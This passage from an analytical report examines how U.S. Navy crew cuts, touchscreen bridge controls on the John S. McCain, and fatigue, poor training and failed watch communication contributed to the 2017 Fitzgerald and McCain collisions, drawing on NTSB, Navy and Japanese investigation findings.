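That limitation matters because maintenance costs were also rising for other reasons. Ships were getting older and spending more time at sea, which causes them to miss repairs whatever the size of their crews. Vice Admiral William Burke, the Navy's deputy chief for readiness and logistics, told the House Armed Services Committee in 2011 that since 2005 an average of 50 ships a year had broken at least one limit on the length of deployments or the time between them, up from an average of five before that.

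The Navy expected repairs to USS Chosin to cost about $35 million, but the cost grew to about $70 million, mostly because inspectors found problems deep in the ship's structure, tanks and hull once it was in dry dock. GAO's 2003 estimate for a planned destroyer implies a saving of about $80,000 a year for each position removed. At that rate, removing 50 sailors would save about $4 million a year, so the unexpected $35 million equals nearly nine years of savings. But shipyards do most structural repairs of this kind, and a bigger crew might not have prevented the need for them.

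GAO's finding undermines the main argument for the cuts, though it does not prove that they cost more than they saved. The Navy had cut crews to free money for other uses, but it could not show a net saving once maintenance was included.

### The Navy puts sailors back

Harvey told Congress in July 2010 that the Navy was already moving sailors back to its ships. Cruisers and destroyers would get more fire controlmen, the technicians who maintain radar and weapons systems, and amphibious ships would get more engineers. The Navy would do this without increasing its total number of sailors. Harvey thought about 324,000 sailors were enough for the planned fleet of 313 ships if the Navy distributed them better. He expected to reverse the decline in readiness within two years if funding was steady.

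At the 2011 hearing, Representative Joe Heck cited plans to add 1,120 positions to the ships with reduced crews and another 285 ashore. Burke confirmed that the Navy would take these from "things that we consider less important" elsewhere in the service. He also acknowledged that the Navy had long concentrated on "fill", the share of positions with someone in them. "Fit", the share held by someone with the right skill and rank, had been only 61 percent, and the Navy now wanted to raise it to 85 percent.

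McCoy warned at the same hearing that the figures would get worse before they improved. The share of inspected Navy vessels rated unsatisfactory or unfit had already risen from 8 percent in 2007 to 24 percent in 2010. The Navy had largely stopped making organized, detailed checks of its surface ships in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and it expected to find more faults now that it had resumed them. Its 2012 budget request was also $367 million less than ship maintenance required, a shortfall large enough to put off about 40 repair periods.

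The Navy's later count of restored positions was higher than the one Heck had cited. According to an appendix to the U.S. Navy's Comprehensive Review, the budget plan beginning in fiscal year 2012 returned about 2,200 positions to ships:

| Type of ship | Positions restored |
|---|---|
| Destroyers | 1,313 |
| Cruisers | 375 |
| Large amphibious assault ships (LHD) | 249 |
| Dock landing ships (LSD 41 class) | 168 |
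| Amphibious transport docks (LPD 17 class) | 108 |

This comes to about 24 positions for each of the 55 destroyers in service in 2009. The average destroyer had lost 41 authorized positions since 2001, so it got back a little more than half. The average cruiser had lost 50 and got back about 17.

For destroyers, the increase was close to what Balisle's panel had recommended as an immediate step. The panel had calculated that 8.4 percent of a crew was always missing, so it proposed raising crews to 110 percent of their authorized positions. After absences, a ship would then have almost exactly its authorized number of people. The panel also wanted a new study of how many sailors it took to maintain a ship as well as operate it. The Navy answered that its model had always included maintenance.

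Inspection results improved after the reversal. The board found 55 percent of the areas it examined to be satisfactory from 2007 to 2010, and 75 percent from 2011 to 2016. But the Navy also increased ship maintenance spending by about $500 million between 2010 and 2012 and added more than 1,000 military positions at its shore repair centers, so the larger crews cannot account for all of the improvement. The ships' overall inspection score hardly changed between 2011 and 2016.

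Restoring a position also did not guarantee a sailor to fill it. The Navy recruited heavily in fiscal year 2013, which raised the number of people at sea, but the gaps returned as those sailors finished their sea assignments and moved ashore. Unfilled positions at sea rose from 1,546 in March 2016 to 6,592 in March 2017, three months before the Fitzgerald collision.

The Navy changed its long-standing watch practices between 2001 and 2004 to reduce crews, then returned to its earlier manning practices in 2013. The Comprehensive Review also found that the Navy gave ships no clear guidance on how to operate after nine years with fewer people on watch. An officer who joined a first ship in 2004 would have spent a whole career under the reduced system and could not be expected to know what the additional watchstanders used to do.

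The Navy's manual described the navigation posts but did not specify when a ship had to staff them. Captains therefore usually copied the watch teams they inherited or remembered from earlier ships, and practice varied widely. Nobody the reviewers interviewed could identify a guide explaining how the bridge equipment was meant to work together in different situations. The command responsible for that equipment had received no revised guidance and was still modernizing bridges for smaller teams.

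## How did plans for a smaller bridge team shape the controls?

The Navy went back to larger watch teams in 2013 but kept equipping its destroyers with bridge equipment it had planned while trying to shrink those teams. The McCain received this equipment, the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, in 2016. The Fitzgerald did not have it in 2017, so the system's faults can help explain only the McCain's collision.

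### From add-ons to a bridge for three people

During the optimal manning years, the Navy bought commercial navigation tools that merchant ships already used and fitted them to existing bridges. It added sensors and computers one at a time as they became available. The Navy's Comprehensive Review calls these "bolt-on" systems. The Navy also modeled the size of the bridge team on merchant ships, with two to four people on the bridge.

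Between 2003 and 2005 the Navy sought approval to spend destroyer construction money on a fully integrated bridge designed for three people. The helm would move forward so that the junior officer of the deck could look out and drive the ship directly while the officer of the deck supervised. Nearby consoles would show the radar picture, electronic charts and data from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio. With these displays, the officer of the deck would need little support from the combat information center.

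The plan also weakened the center's role as a separate check on the bridge. The officer of the deck can see the same data on a screen, but must then work out alone what the data mean.

Miller, Rose and colleagues investigated the McCain's controls for the news organization ProPublica in 2019. They reported that the Navy gave the defence company Northrop Grumman a first contract for the new control system in July 2008, with an initial payment of just under $7 million. The Navy told Congress that the key benefit was operating with fewer watchstanders, along with lighter workloads and safer navigation. In 2011, USS John Paul Jones became the first destroyer to sail with the system. Each installation required more than three miles of cable, and the Navy could convert only three or four ships a year. Northrop Grumman kept improving the design in the meantime, so the controls differed from ship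 to ship.

The Navy committed almost half a billion dollars to equip more than 60 destroyers, or roughly $8 million each. GAO's 2003 estimate implies that each position cost $80,000 a year, so a ship would have to sail with five fewer sailors for 20 years to recover the cost. This is a rough guide, since the Navy would have had to replace some of the old equipment anyway.

The combined picture of surrounding traffic, which was supposed to make up for the missing people, was slow to arrive, and it failed in crowded water, where a small team would have needed it most. At first the Navy did not allow ships to connect AIS to the new system because of the risk of cyberattack. Later, technical problems that varied from ship to ship interfered. In 2014 Navy officials discovered that one component malfunctioned when it tracked more than 150 vessels, and they told sailors to delete some before reaching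 that number. On the McCain, radar data could overload the electronic chart in heavy traffic, so watchstanders disabled the connection. They could still see the data on separate consoles, but they had to combine it themselves.

One problem was that nobody in the Navy was responsible for the bridge as a whole. The Navy designed the combat information center as a single room and kept its equipment, layout and training consistent over the life of the ship. On the bridge, separate offices managed the radar, the charts and the steering controls, each with its own budget and schedule. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, said the Navy had no bridge design specification that builders had to follow, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). Some crews bought commercial radars that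 put everything on one console, which made the bridges even less alike, and some of these radars interfered with the ships' other sensors.

### Instructions for a team that no longer existed

The documents for the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System still described the design as based on optimal manning, and the training for ships included optimal manning practices. The McCain therefore received new controls with instructions for a smaller team three years after the Navy had officially returned to its earlier manning levels.

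Three months before installation began, the Navy sent the McCain a long assessment of how the new equipment would affect staffing and training. The assessment was supposed to prepare the ship for the change, but it omitted the training requirements for the enlisted sailors who stand watch at the helm. It also left unclear whether existing qualifications remained valid, so the ship had to decide.

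The reviewers compared this with a notice to a submarine that was about to receive new tactical systems. Surface ships had no equivalent of this notice, which stated that the installation invalidated the qualifications of the officer of the deck, the sonar supervisor and several other watchstanders. It also set out how they were to requalify in phases and who would monitor their progress.

The surface and submarine forces also set training priorities differently. After the Balisle report, the Navy created a committee to coordinate training for surface ships, modelled on one for submarines. Representatives of the operating force had the most influence on the submarine committee and concentrated on what individual boats needed, while the office that controlled the money had the most influence on the surface committee and concentrated on balancing competing costs. When surface training fell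 short, it was unclear who was accountable.

Submarines also did much better in Navy inspections of navigation equipment. Over two years, inspectors initially found an average of 35 faults on cruisers, destroyers and minesweepers, and six on submarines, although the basic equipment was the same. Experts told the reviewers that submarine technicians both operate and maintain their equipment, and tend to be more proficient. The comparison suggests that the surface force's problems were not inherent in the equipment, though it does not isolate the effect of training.

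### Stations, throttles and modes

The Integrated Bridge and Navigation System combines electronic charts, a radar aid that automatically tracks other vessels, and a ship control system for steering and engines, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Northrop Grumman to provide bridge navigation systems*. Sailors can control the ship from four places on the bridge or from after steering.

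On the McCain, the helm and lee helm were neighbouring touchscreen consoles. One sailor could control both steering and speed from the helm, or keep the steering and transfer engine control to a second sailor at the lee helm. A small box on each screen showed which station controlled the steering, in green text slightly larger than 12-point type.

Speed, or thrust, is more complicated because the ship has two propeller shafts, one on each side. When the throttles are "ganged", moving one shaft's control moves the other's by the same amount. Otherwise, each control affects only its own shaft, so slowing the left shaft while the right one keeps running fast turns the ship left even with its rudders straight, like a rowboat with one rower pulling harder than the other.

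Transferring thrust control from the helm to the lee helm took two steps, one for each shaft, and separated the throttles. The sailor who received them then had to tick a box on the screen to link, or "gang", them again. According to *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule's summary of the Navy and NTSB reports, the NTSB found that the Navy's operating procedures contained no steps for transferring engine control between bridge stations or for ganging the throttles, and no warning that some actions would automatically separate them. The NTSB also found that the technical manual did not explain what the "ganged" indicator meant.

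The rules for moving control between stations depend on the mode of the system:

| | Computer-assisted modes | Backup manual mode |
|---|---|---|
| Transferring steering | Sailors at both stations must act | One station can take the steering without the other's agreement |
| Purpose | Normal operation, with a safeguard against accidental transfers | Lets another station take over if, for example, an attack destroys the bridge |

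The helm and after steering also each have a red override button. Pressing it transfers control to that station from whichever station had it.

Backup manual mode makes sense for a warship, because sailors in after steering must be able to take control without the bridge's agreement if the bridge is destroyed. But captains were also using it routinely. The McCain's captain told the NTSB that it gave a more direct connection to the steering, and that other captains had said they preferred it too. Miller and colleagues report that he and two other captains based in Japan considered the automated functions too complex for crowded waters. By avoiding the automation, they also lost the safeguard against accidental transfers. The NTSB listed this mode among the factors contributing to the McCain collision, because it allowed sailors at one station to take the steering unintentionally. The board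 recommended permanent guidance on which mode destroyers should use, according to the announcement of its findings, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*.

The system also made it harder to add a person to the watch. One sailor could handle both steering and speed without transferring any controls. Bringing in a second sailor, the traditional way to lighten the helmsman's load, now required a touchscreen procedure with several chances for error. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* adds that the Navy's manual did not fully describe how to split steering and thrust between stations in backup mode. That omission would fit a design in which one person normally did both jobs, though it may simply have been the result of careless documentation.

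After the collision, the Navy ordered every destroyer with the system to use two sailors, one for steering and one for speed. A second order, in the autumn of 2018, required captains to certify that their crews knew how to transfer control between stations. The Navy kept the controls but gave up some of the labour saving for which it had bought the system.

### What operators did with the touchscreens

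The Comprehensive Review also examined human factors engineering, the practice of designing equipment around what its operators can see, reach and understand. It found that the touchscreens were so crowded with controls and displays that most of the watchstanders interviewed used the backup trackball and buttons. These sailors considered the touchscreen throttle unusable. A former Navy technician told Miller and colleagues that technicians sometimes disabled the touchscreen so that an accidental tap could not move the rudder.

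Fault messages were another problem. They filled a crowded part of the display, were hard to interpret and appeared so often that crews came to treat them as normal. In August 2017, the McCain's system issued 63 alerts, most of them about steering and most quickly fixed. Warnings that usually prove harmless give sailors little reason to act on the next one, but they can also make sailors quick to believe that the steering has failed when it has not.

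The new controls also had real faults. Eight of the first 12 ships fitted with the Integrated Bridge System, from which the McCain's system developed, immediately reported intermittently losing control of the throttles when changing speed quickly. The cause was how the networked computers handled messages between control stations, and the Navy needed nine months to fix it across the fleet. These reports are stronger evidence of poor testing than the sailors' complaints, because eight ships out of 12 is too many to blame on unskilled crews. The Comprehensive Review recommended that the Navy not modernize such controls if it considered thorough testing too expensive or slow.

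Specialists at the Navy's research center in Dahlgren, Virginia, which was known for human factors work, could have helped, but the center's leading experts said nobody had involved them in specific reviews of the new bridge systems. These experts also had some gaps in their knowledge of modern industrial standards for safety-critical controls.

Other industries had been more cautious. When Boeing introduced electronic flight controls on its 777 airliner, it kept conventional cockpit controls and made the plane's response feel familiar to pilots. Civilian ships, and the Navy's own civilian-crewed supply ships, also kept separate, familiar controls when they adopted electronic navigation. The reviewers thought designers tended to add automation to save money without considering its effect on people trained on the older equipment. Some crews dealt with the complexity by posting technicians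 on the bridge during difficult manoeuvres, so equipment meant to reduce the number of people there sometimes increased it.

The NTSB concluded that the design of the McCain's touchscreen controls made the errors that led to the collision more likely. According to Riviera, a maritime publisher that quotes the report, the board noted that a mechanical throttle gives immediate feedback by both touch and sight. The board also recommended that the Navy follow ASTM F1166, an industry standard for designing ship systems around their operators.

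But some of the missing feedback was available elsewhere. When NTSB investigators visited a similar destroyer, they could see displays of propeller speed and pitch from almost anywhere on the bridge. On the McCain, the throttles stayed mismatched for more than a minute and nobody noticed. A pair of levers would have shown the mismatch to the sailor handling the engines, which would probably have helped, but it might not have been enough for a team already preoccupied with the steering.

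### Merchant ships manage with two

A small bridge team can be safe. Designers plan for a routine bridge team of two people on modern cargo ships and four on cruise ships. The Comprehensive Review gave these figures for comparison with Navy bridges, most of which were still laid out for a larger team.

The Navy had copied the size of the merchant team without several of the conditions that support it. A merchant bridge brings navigation data together for its users, and its team includes licensed mariners. ProPublica points out that the sailors at a destroyer's steering and thrust controls are often among the least experienced in the crew. A warship also has a harder task because it manoeuvres for tactical reasons, has to protect its network from attack and needs ways to keep steering after battle damage. That last requirement led to the backup mode that let one station take control alone.

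Even in the merchant service, a small team has less protection if one of its members fails, as the ACX Crystal's watch officer did.

The Navy came closer to the merchant approach on new ships. It designed the bridges of the Zumwalt-class destroyer and the littoral combat ship, a small, fast vessel, as "cockpits", which forced engineers to integrate the equipment from the start. GAO had recommended this kind of planning in 2003. But the training material for the Zumwalt's systems arrived late, and the Navy's education command refused to use it in its schools because the quality was too poor.

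### The return to physical throttles

After the collisions, the Navy's engineers surveyed the fleet and found that sailors overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Galinis said sailors most often asked for throttles they could use. He called the destroyers' helm controls "overly complex" and announced in August 2019 that the Navy would bring back physical throttles.

The plan covered every destroyer with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System. The Navy wanted a kit its engineers could install during a short maintenance period, starting in the summer of 2020 with USS Ramage, as Task & Purpose reported. It also wanted information to appear in the same place on every screen, so that sailors who changed ships would not have to search for the heading. In December 2019 the Navy expected to refit 32 existing destroyers over seven years and to build new ones with physical throttles and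 simpler touchscreens. It chose Northrop Grumman, the maker of the original system, to do the work.

That schedule runs to about the end of 2026, and several crews were still waiting in 2022 and 2023. In November 2022, sailors from USS Mitscher and USS Mahan took a course at the Navy's engineering center in Philadelphia but had yet to receive the accompanying software (Sullivan 2023, *NSWCPD Hosts Steering & Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*). Twelve sailors from USS Gonzalez took the course in March 2023 and were also waiting for the upgrade, according to DVIDS's *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*. The Fitzgerald's crew followed in May. By then that ship had a version of the touchscreen system too, and the Navy planned to install the improved one the next year (Sullivan 2023).

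These announcements show that the Navy was carrying out the decision, but they do not include the number of ships with the new throttles, so it is unclear from them whether the Navy kept to the seven-year plan.

Meanwhile the Navy began to replace the control system itself. In September 2023 it invited small businesses to bid on designing and building a new one for the class, according to SAM Daily's *DDG 51 Ship Control System Solicitation N00024-23-R-4205 Synopsis* (2023). Its own engineers were also adapting software they had first written for aircraft carriers. A manager at the Philadelphia center said in DVIDS's *NSWC Philadelphia Completes Preliminary Design Review of the Ship Control System-Government* that the newest carriers had come with a commercial control system that failed to meet the design requirements the Navy set after the collisions.

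USS Delbert D. Black was the first destroyer to get the government-owned software. Before the installation, its sailors trained on a full mock-up of a destroyer bridge where instructors could simulate faults, according to Ell (2025), in *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors*. Human factors specialists from Dahlgren, whom the Navy had left out of the earlier reviews, were helping to design the software. In May 2025 the Philadelphia engineers were still supporting both older systems alongside the new one, so a sailor who moved between destroyers could still find unfamiliar controls.

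## What went wrong aboard the Fitzgerald?

The Fitzgerald, which still had its older bridge controls, was required to give way to the ACX Crystal, but its officers did not turn or slow down in time to avoid a collision. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* gives the probable cause as the bridge team's failure to take early and substantial action to avoid the other ship. The contributing factors it lists include poor communication and cooperation among the crew on the bridge and in the combat information center, the captain's insufficient planning for the hazards of the route, and the Navy's ineffective oversight of the ship's schedule, crew training and fatigue.

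### A full day before the watch

The crew had to be ready for work by 6 a.m. on 16 June. According to the U.S. Navy's timeline, the ship left its pier at 11:30 a.m., anchored to load ammunition, got under way again at 4:24 p.m. and practised helicopter landings until after 9 p.m. It then sent a training team ashore by small boat, which took until about 11 p.m. The crew reinforced the watch four times during the day, twice with the sea and anchor detail and twice with the modified navigation detail.

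The three officers who took over the bridge at 10 p.m. had got up between 4 and 6 that morning, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Marine Accident Investigation Report* (2019). They had a break before the watch, but the ships collided about 20 hours after they got up.

The sailors of the deck division, who handle lines, anchors and boats, were worse off because they had taken part in every event of the day and had not slept before the watch. The ship's senior enlisted leader did not know this. Navy Times' *A warship doomed by ‘confusion, indecision, and ultimately panic’ on the bridge* reports these findings from a confidential investigation by Rear Admiral Brian Fort. In a survey of the crew earlier that year, one sailor had written, "Your people are exhausted mentally and physically."

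The NTSB examined the watchbills, the lists of who stands which post, and found that the ship appeared to meet the requirements for Condition III. Defense News' *Fitzgerald revisited* (2020), which reprints parts of the NTSB's report, describes this as basically fully manned. But records of work and rest showed that the ship could not keep this schedule and also give its crew the required eight hours of rest a day. The NTSB thought it "conceivable" that this level of manning had degraded the watch.

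A larger crew could have shared the day's work, but cancelling some events would have helped too. The board's firm conclusion was about the Navy's oversight of scheduling, training and fatigue, and did not mention crew size. The Fitzgerald was hurrying to complete certifications before returning to its deployment. The ship's superiors ashore had helped draw up the schedule, and the NTSB found that such schedules seemed normal for Navy ships in the area, as LaGrone reported for USNI News.

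### Into the shipping lanes

The captain, Commander Bryce Benson, left the bridge at 11 p.m. The second-in-command and the navigator soon followed. Benson had commanded the ship for five weeks, after serving as its second-in-command, and had never before taken it from Sagami Bay to the open sea as captain. In mid-May, shortly after he took over, the ship had a near-collision, and its leaders had not tried to find out why it happened.

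Fort thought it inexplicable that neither of the two senior officers stayed on the bridge, but he found this was routine on the Fitzgerald. In 78 days under way from February to May, the captain was on the bridge only four times between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Benson's predecessor was captain for most of that period, and he told Navy Times that he stopped by the bridge every night before going to bed.

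The route led south past the island of Oshima and towards ships coming out of a traffic separation scheme, which puts ships heading in opposite directions in separate lanes. Eastbound ships leaving the scheme would approach from the Fitzgerald's right. Under the international rules, a ship that meets another crossing from its right must keep out of the way and, if possible, avoid passing in front. The Japan Coast Guard's sailing directions describe this coast as the most congested in Japan and identify these waters in particular as a place where ships cross paths. But the Fitzgerald's route was planned without taking the lanes into account, and the key supervisors on watch did not know about them.

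The captain's orders for the night also raised the ship's planned speed from 16 knots to 20 for four hours to make time for engineering training. The Navy later judged 20 knots unsafe for the number of ships nearby.

The captain's standing orders required the officer of the deck to call him whenever another ship would pass within three nautical miles. The Navy's timeline shows at least six points between 11:50 p.m. and 1:25 a.m. when such ships were nearby and the bridge team did not call him. The team did report four ships to him at about 12:30 a.m., and he gave no specific instructions. The watchstanders did not work out the course or speed of any of these ships.

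If the officer of the deck had obeyed the order to call the captain, she would have called him about every 15 minutes, and he would hardly have slept. In traffic this heavy, calling the captain was no substitute for having an experienced officer on the bridge. The NTSB criticized the captain for not adding one to the watch, according to gCaptain's *NTSB Issues Safety Recommendations in USS Fitzgerald Collision Investigation*.

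At about 12:52 a.m. the officer on watch aboard a coastal cement tanker became worried that the Fitzgerald was turning towards his ship. He flashed a searchlight at the destroyer seven times, then seven times again, and saw no reaction. According to the Navy's timeline, the Fitzgerald crossed a ship's bow at 1:08 at a distance of about 650 yards. The Japan Transport Safety Board puts what appears to be the same encounter at 0.6 to 0.7 nautical miles, or at least 1,200 yards. Nobody called the captain, although either distance was well inside the limit for doing so.

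### Two container ships on the right

Two container ships were then approaching from the right on roughly parallel courses. The Wan Hai 266 was nearer, and the ACX Crystal was to its south. At about 1:05 the officer of the deck saw both on her radar. She expected to pass about 1,500 yards in front of the Wan Hai, but the Crystal kept dropping off the screen, so she could not predict how close it would come. An attempt to track it at 1:10 also failed.

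At 1:17 she plotted a ship she thought was the Crystal and calculated that it would pass 1,500 yards to the right. The Navy could not determine which ship she had plotted. The distance matches her earlier prediction for the Wan Hai, so she may have tracked that ship twice. She did not notice that the Crystal began turning left in the same minute, from a course of 88 degrees to 69. The turn would have made even a correct prediction out of date within minutes.

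The Automatic Identification System could have cleared up the confusion. The Fitzgerald was receiving other ships' data, including the Crystal's name, course and speed, though it was not transmitting its own. The system was not linked to the radar display, so someone had to look at it separately. The supervisors responsible for tracking other ships did not use it.

The Japanese investigators reconstructed the final minutes from the Crystal's broadcasts and radar recordings made aboard the Wan Hai. Combined with the Navy's timeline, they give this sequence:

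| Time (a.m.) | Distance apart (nautical miles) | Direction from the Fitzgerald to the Crystal | Aboard the Fitzgerald | Aboard the Crystal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 6.1 | 222.1° | The junior officer of the deck sees the Crystal and warns of a crossing | Holds its new course |
| 1:24 | 3.9 | 224.0° | The ship begins turning right, from 190° to 200° | Holds course |
| 1:25 | 3.4 | 224.5° | The officer of the deck notices the Crystal closing rapidly | The watch officer notices the Fitzgerald |
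| 1:27 | 2.2 | 224.7° | The officer of the deck orders a right turn, cancels it, then orders a left turn and more speed | Holds course |
| 1:28 | 1.7 | 224.9° | Nobody has carried out the last orders | The watch officer has flashed a signal lamp |
| 1:29 | 1.1 | 227.2° | The boatswain's mate of the watch takes the helm to turn left | Begins turning right |
| 1:30 | 0.5 | 229.4° | Still close to its old course | Turns harder right |

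The third column shows the danger most clearly. If the direction to another ship stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two will collide. Between 1:24 and 1:28 the direction changed by less than one degree. An officer or lookout can check the direction with a compass, without radar.

The junior officer of the deck recognized the danger. She looked at the Crystal through the large binoculars on the right side of the bridge and got the officer of the deck to look too. About eight to ten minutes before the collision, when slowing down would still have counted as early action, she recommended it. The officer of the deck refused because she thought it would confuse the situation with the other ships nearby. The officer of the deck had been preparing a report to the captain but never delivered it. Defense News argues that the disagreement alone should have led the two officers to wake him.

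### The turn at 1:24

The Fitzgerald then turned right by 10 degrees. The NTSB calculated that without this turn, the ship would have passed about half a nautical mile in front of the Crystal. The Navy's 2017 report instead states that the ship kept a constant course of 190 degrees.

The NTSB called the turn unexplained, because nobody gave a reason for it in interviews. The Japanese investigators wrote that the officer of the deck was following her planned route, and thought it somewhat likely that she believed she could pass ahead of the Crystal. They worked from written statements supplied by the US Coast Guard, because the authorities did not let them interview the destroyer's crew, as The Japan Times (2019) reported. Defense News suggests instead that the turn was a botched attempt to avoid the Crystal.

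The planned route is the more likely explanation. The ship had already made two turns of 10 degrees or less that night, and a turn that small is a poor way to avoid another ship. In either case, plotting the other ship's movement on paper or by radar would have shown that the new course led to a collision.

The turn changed a probable near miss into a collision, but it does not fully explain the accident. Even without it, passing half a mile in front of a large ship at night would have been far too close under the captain's orders, and the Fitzgerald would still have broken its duty to act early.

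### The late orders and the impact

By 1:25, interference on the officer of the deck's radar was hiding ships two to three nautical miles away, just as the Crystal came within that distance. The officer considered turning right to pass behind both container ships, but told investigators she decided against it because it would take the destroyer closer to land. The coast was 8.2 miles away, or about 25 minutes at 20 knots, so she had room to turn.

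At 1:27 she ordered a right turn to 240 degrees, then cancelled it within a minute and ordered a sharp left turn and full speed. The Japanese investigators could not find out why she changed her mind or why the second set of orders was not carried out at once. The boatswain's mate of the watch, a more senior sailor, took over the helm at 1:29 and carried them out. The delay lasted up to two minutes, during which the ship covered about two-thirds of a nautical mile. The track reconstructed from the Wan Hai's radar shows the Fitzgerald still heading 200 degrees seven seconds before impact, although radar tracking shows turns with a slight lag.

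Nobody on the bridge radioed the Crystal or sounded the danger signal, which is at least five short blasts on the whistle. No one sounded the collision alarm to warn the crew either, and some of the sailors in the flooded compartment slept through the impact.

The Crystal hit the right side of the Fitzgerald at 1:30:34. The upper part of its bow crushed the captain's cabin, and the hole below the waterline measured about 13 by 17 feet. Five sailors broke down the cabin door with a sledgehammer and a kettlebell and found Benson hanging from the side of the ship. The crew could no longer steer from the bridge, so they steered the ship home from the after steering station at three to five knots. One sailor who had escaped from the flooded compartment stood watch there for 15 hours.

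### Posts left empty and posts filled badly

The clearest gap was on the right side of the bridge. The Navy found that the watchstanders acting as lookouts searched only to the left, while all three ships that posed a risk of collision were on the right. In 2004 the Navy began allowing its destroyers to sail without dedicated side lookouts in typical conditions, though it officially restored its earlier practices in 2013. The Navy did not explain in its published findings why nobody covered the right side.

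A lookout there might have reported the Crystal earlier and would have had no duty but to keep watching it. But the junior officer of the deck saw the ship ten minutes before the collision and warned her superior, who did not act. The empty post therefore made the collision more likely but does not fully explain it.

The combat information center was staffed but gave the bridge no useful information. One sailor, using a camera, saw at least 80 vessels but apparently did not tell the others on watch. The surface warfare coordinator, who helped track nearby ships, told investigators that contacts kept popping up on his radar and that his supervisor's screen was cluttered. He did not report the problem to anyone above him, although the watch included a technician who could have examined the equipment.

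The bridge team did not ask for help either. The officer of the deck would not talk to the center because, Fort found, its watchstanders "had given her bad information in the past". Another junior officer told Fort's investigators that she could not trust the person next to her. One more radar operator would probably have made little difference while the bridge and center teams were not sharing information.

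The radar trouble came from both faulty equipment and improper use. According to Defense News, Fort found that the crew had set the radar for the open ocean and not adjusted it for heavy traffic close to land. The U.S. Navy found that watchstanders did not understand the basics of radar. It also found that supervisors had come to accept equipment faults as routine and did not try to get them fixed.

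Inexperience explains some of these failures better than others. The Japanese investigators recorded the service of the three watch officers on the bridge:

| Officer | Service before the collision |
|---|---|
| Officer of the deck | Joined the Navy in 2013; on her second ship, which she joined in May 2016 |
| Junior officer of the deck | Joined in 2012; on her third ship |
| Third watch officer | Joined in October 2016; finished a basic officer course in May 2017 |

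Only the third watch officer was a newcomer. The officer of the deck had been aboard for a year, but the NTSB found her poorly trained. She did not know how to respond to the situation and did not understand bridge resource management, the practice of making full use of the people, equipment and information on a bridge. The Navy judged that the ship's officers as a group had an unsatisfactory knowledge of the international navigation rules. All three watch officers had joined after 2003, when the Navy abolished its six-month course for new officers.

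The NTSB listed "gaps in manning" among several conditions that can lead to errors when combined with inexperience, weak training and an aggressive schedule. It did not link any particular mistake that night to a vacant position. The evidence for a staffing problem is strongest on fatigue, because the same sailors had to do the day's work and then stand watch. It is weaker on the decisions at 1:20 and 1:24, which officers made at their assigned posts.

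### The ACX Crystal's part

The Crystal had two people on watch, an officer and a sailor. The officer had been at sea since 1987 and had sailed through these waters more than 50 times. He noticed the Fitzgerald at about 1:25, when it was three nautical miles away. The NTSB counted this late detection, and what he did next, among the contributing causes.

The Fitzgerald was harder to notice than a merchant ship because it was not broadcasting its position. But the officer on the Wan Hai identified it as a warship at about 1:15, when the recorded positions put it about seven nautical miles from his ship. The Navy stated that the destroyer's navigation lights were on, and the officers of the Crystal and the cement tanker both described seeing them. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Issues Final Report on USS Fitzgerald Collision* (2020) reported that the destroyer's lights were out, which seems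 to be wrong.

The Crystal had the right of way and was supposed to hold its course and speed at first. Its watch officer assumed that the Fitzgerald would turn. When it did not, he flashed a signal lamp at 1:27:35, three minutes before the collision, and kept going, believing the destroyer would see the light. None of the Fitzgerald's three watch officers noticed it. The Japan Transport Safety Board pointed out that the lamp did not count as the warning signal required by the rules, which he should have sounded on the whistle.

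He did not call his captain either, although company orders required it if another ship was going to pass within one nautical mile. He began turning right 81 seconds before the collision. The Crystal had needed 90 seconds to turn through a right angle in sea trials at full speed without cargo, and it was carrying containers that night.

The NTSB recommended that the Crystal's operator give its officers more training in the collision rules and in radar. It asked the Navy to revise its courses in bridge resource management and how it trains and qualifies officers of the deck on the same rules. It also recommended that Navy ships broadcast their positions near merchant traffic unless doing so would compromise tactical operations.

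## What went wrong aboard the John S. McCain?

Nine weeks after the Fitzgerald collision, the McCain turned across the bow of a tanker it was overtaking. Its bridge was well staffed. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had been there for four hours, his second-in-command was with him, and about a dozen others were on watch. The NTSB found that the steering worked throughout. The crew unknowingly moved steering control from one console to another, concluded that the steering had failed, and made the ship turn faster while trying to recover.

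### The approach to the strait

The McCain left Yokosuka on 26 May 2017 for a six-month deployment and was due in Singapore on 21 August. The night was dark and overcast, with a calm sea. According to the U.S. Navy's timeline, the modified navigation detail joined the watch at 4:18 a.m. At 4:36 the captain ordered the steering switched from automatic control to backup manual, the mode that lets one station take over the steering without another's agreement. At about the same time, the sailors following other ships on one of the radars switched it from automatic to manual tracking.

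The crew detected the Alnic at about 4:54, within eight nautical miles and in a group of ships going the same way. Nobody discussed how to pass them. Detours around traffic had put the McCain behind schedule, so at 5:00 the navigator recommended speeding up to 18 knots. By 5:14 the ship was going 20 knots, about twice the Alnic's speed, and it passed some vessels from as close as 600 yards.

In Soule's reconstruction, *HRO 9i Collision at Sea*, the officer of the deck and the conning officer had to judge the courses of several nearby ships from their lights while the bridge, the navigation team and the combat information center reported to them almost continuously. Supervisors called the display of other ships' broadcast positions "useless" because it was so cluttered. At this point the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course and adjust the speed at the same time,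 and ordered a second sailor to take over the engines. Soule criticizes both the Navy and the NTSB for not establishing how the captain worded the order or what confused the people carrying it out.

### Three and a half minutes

The sequence below combines the Navy's timeline with *In the Matter of Energetic Tank, Inc* (2024), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, on how to divide the blame between the Navy and the tanker's owner. The court timed the captain's order at about 5:20:30, roughly a minute later than the Navy did.

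| Time (a.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5:20:30 | The captain orders steering and speed split between two sailors |
| 5:20:39 | Steering moves to the lee helm, and the rudders return to the centre |
| 5:20:47 | The lee helm takes control of the left propeller shaft |
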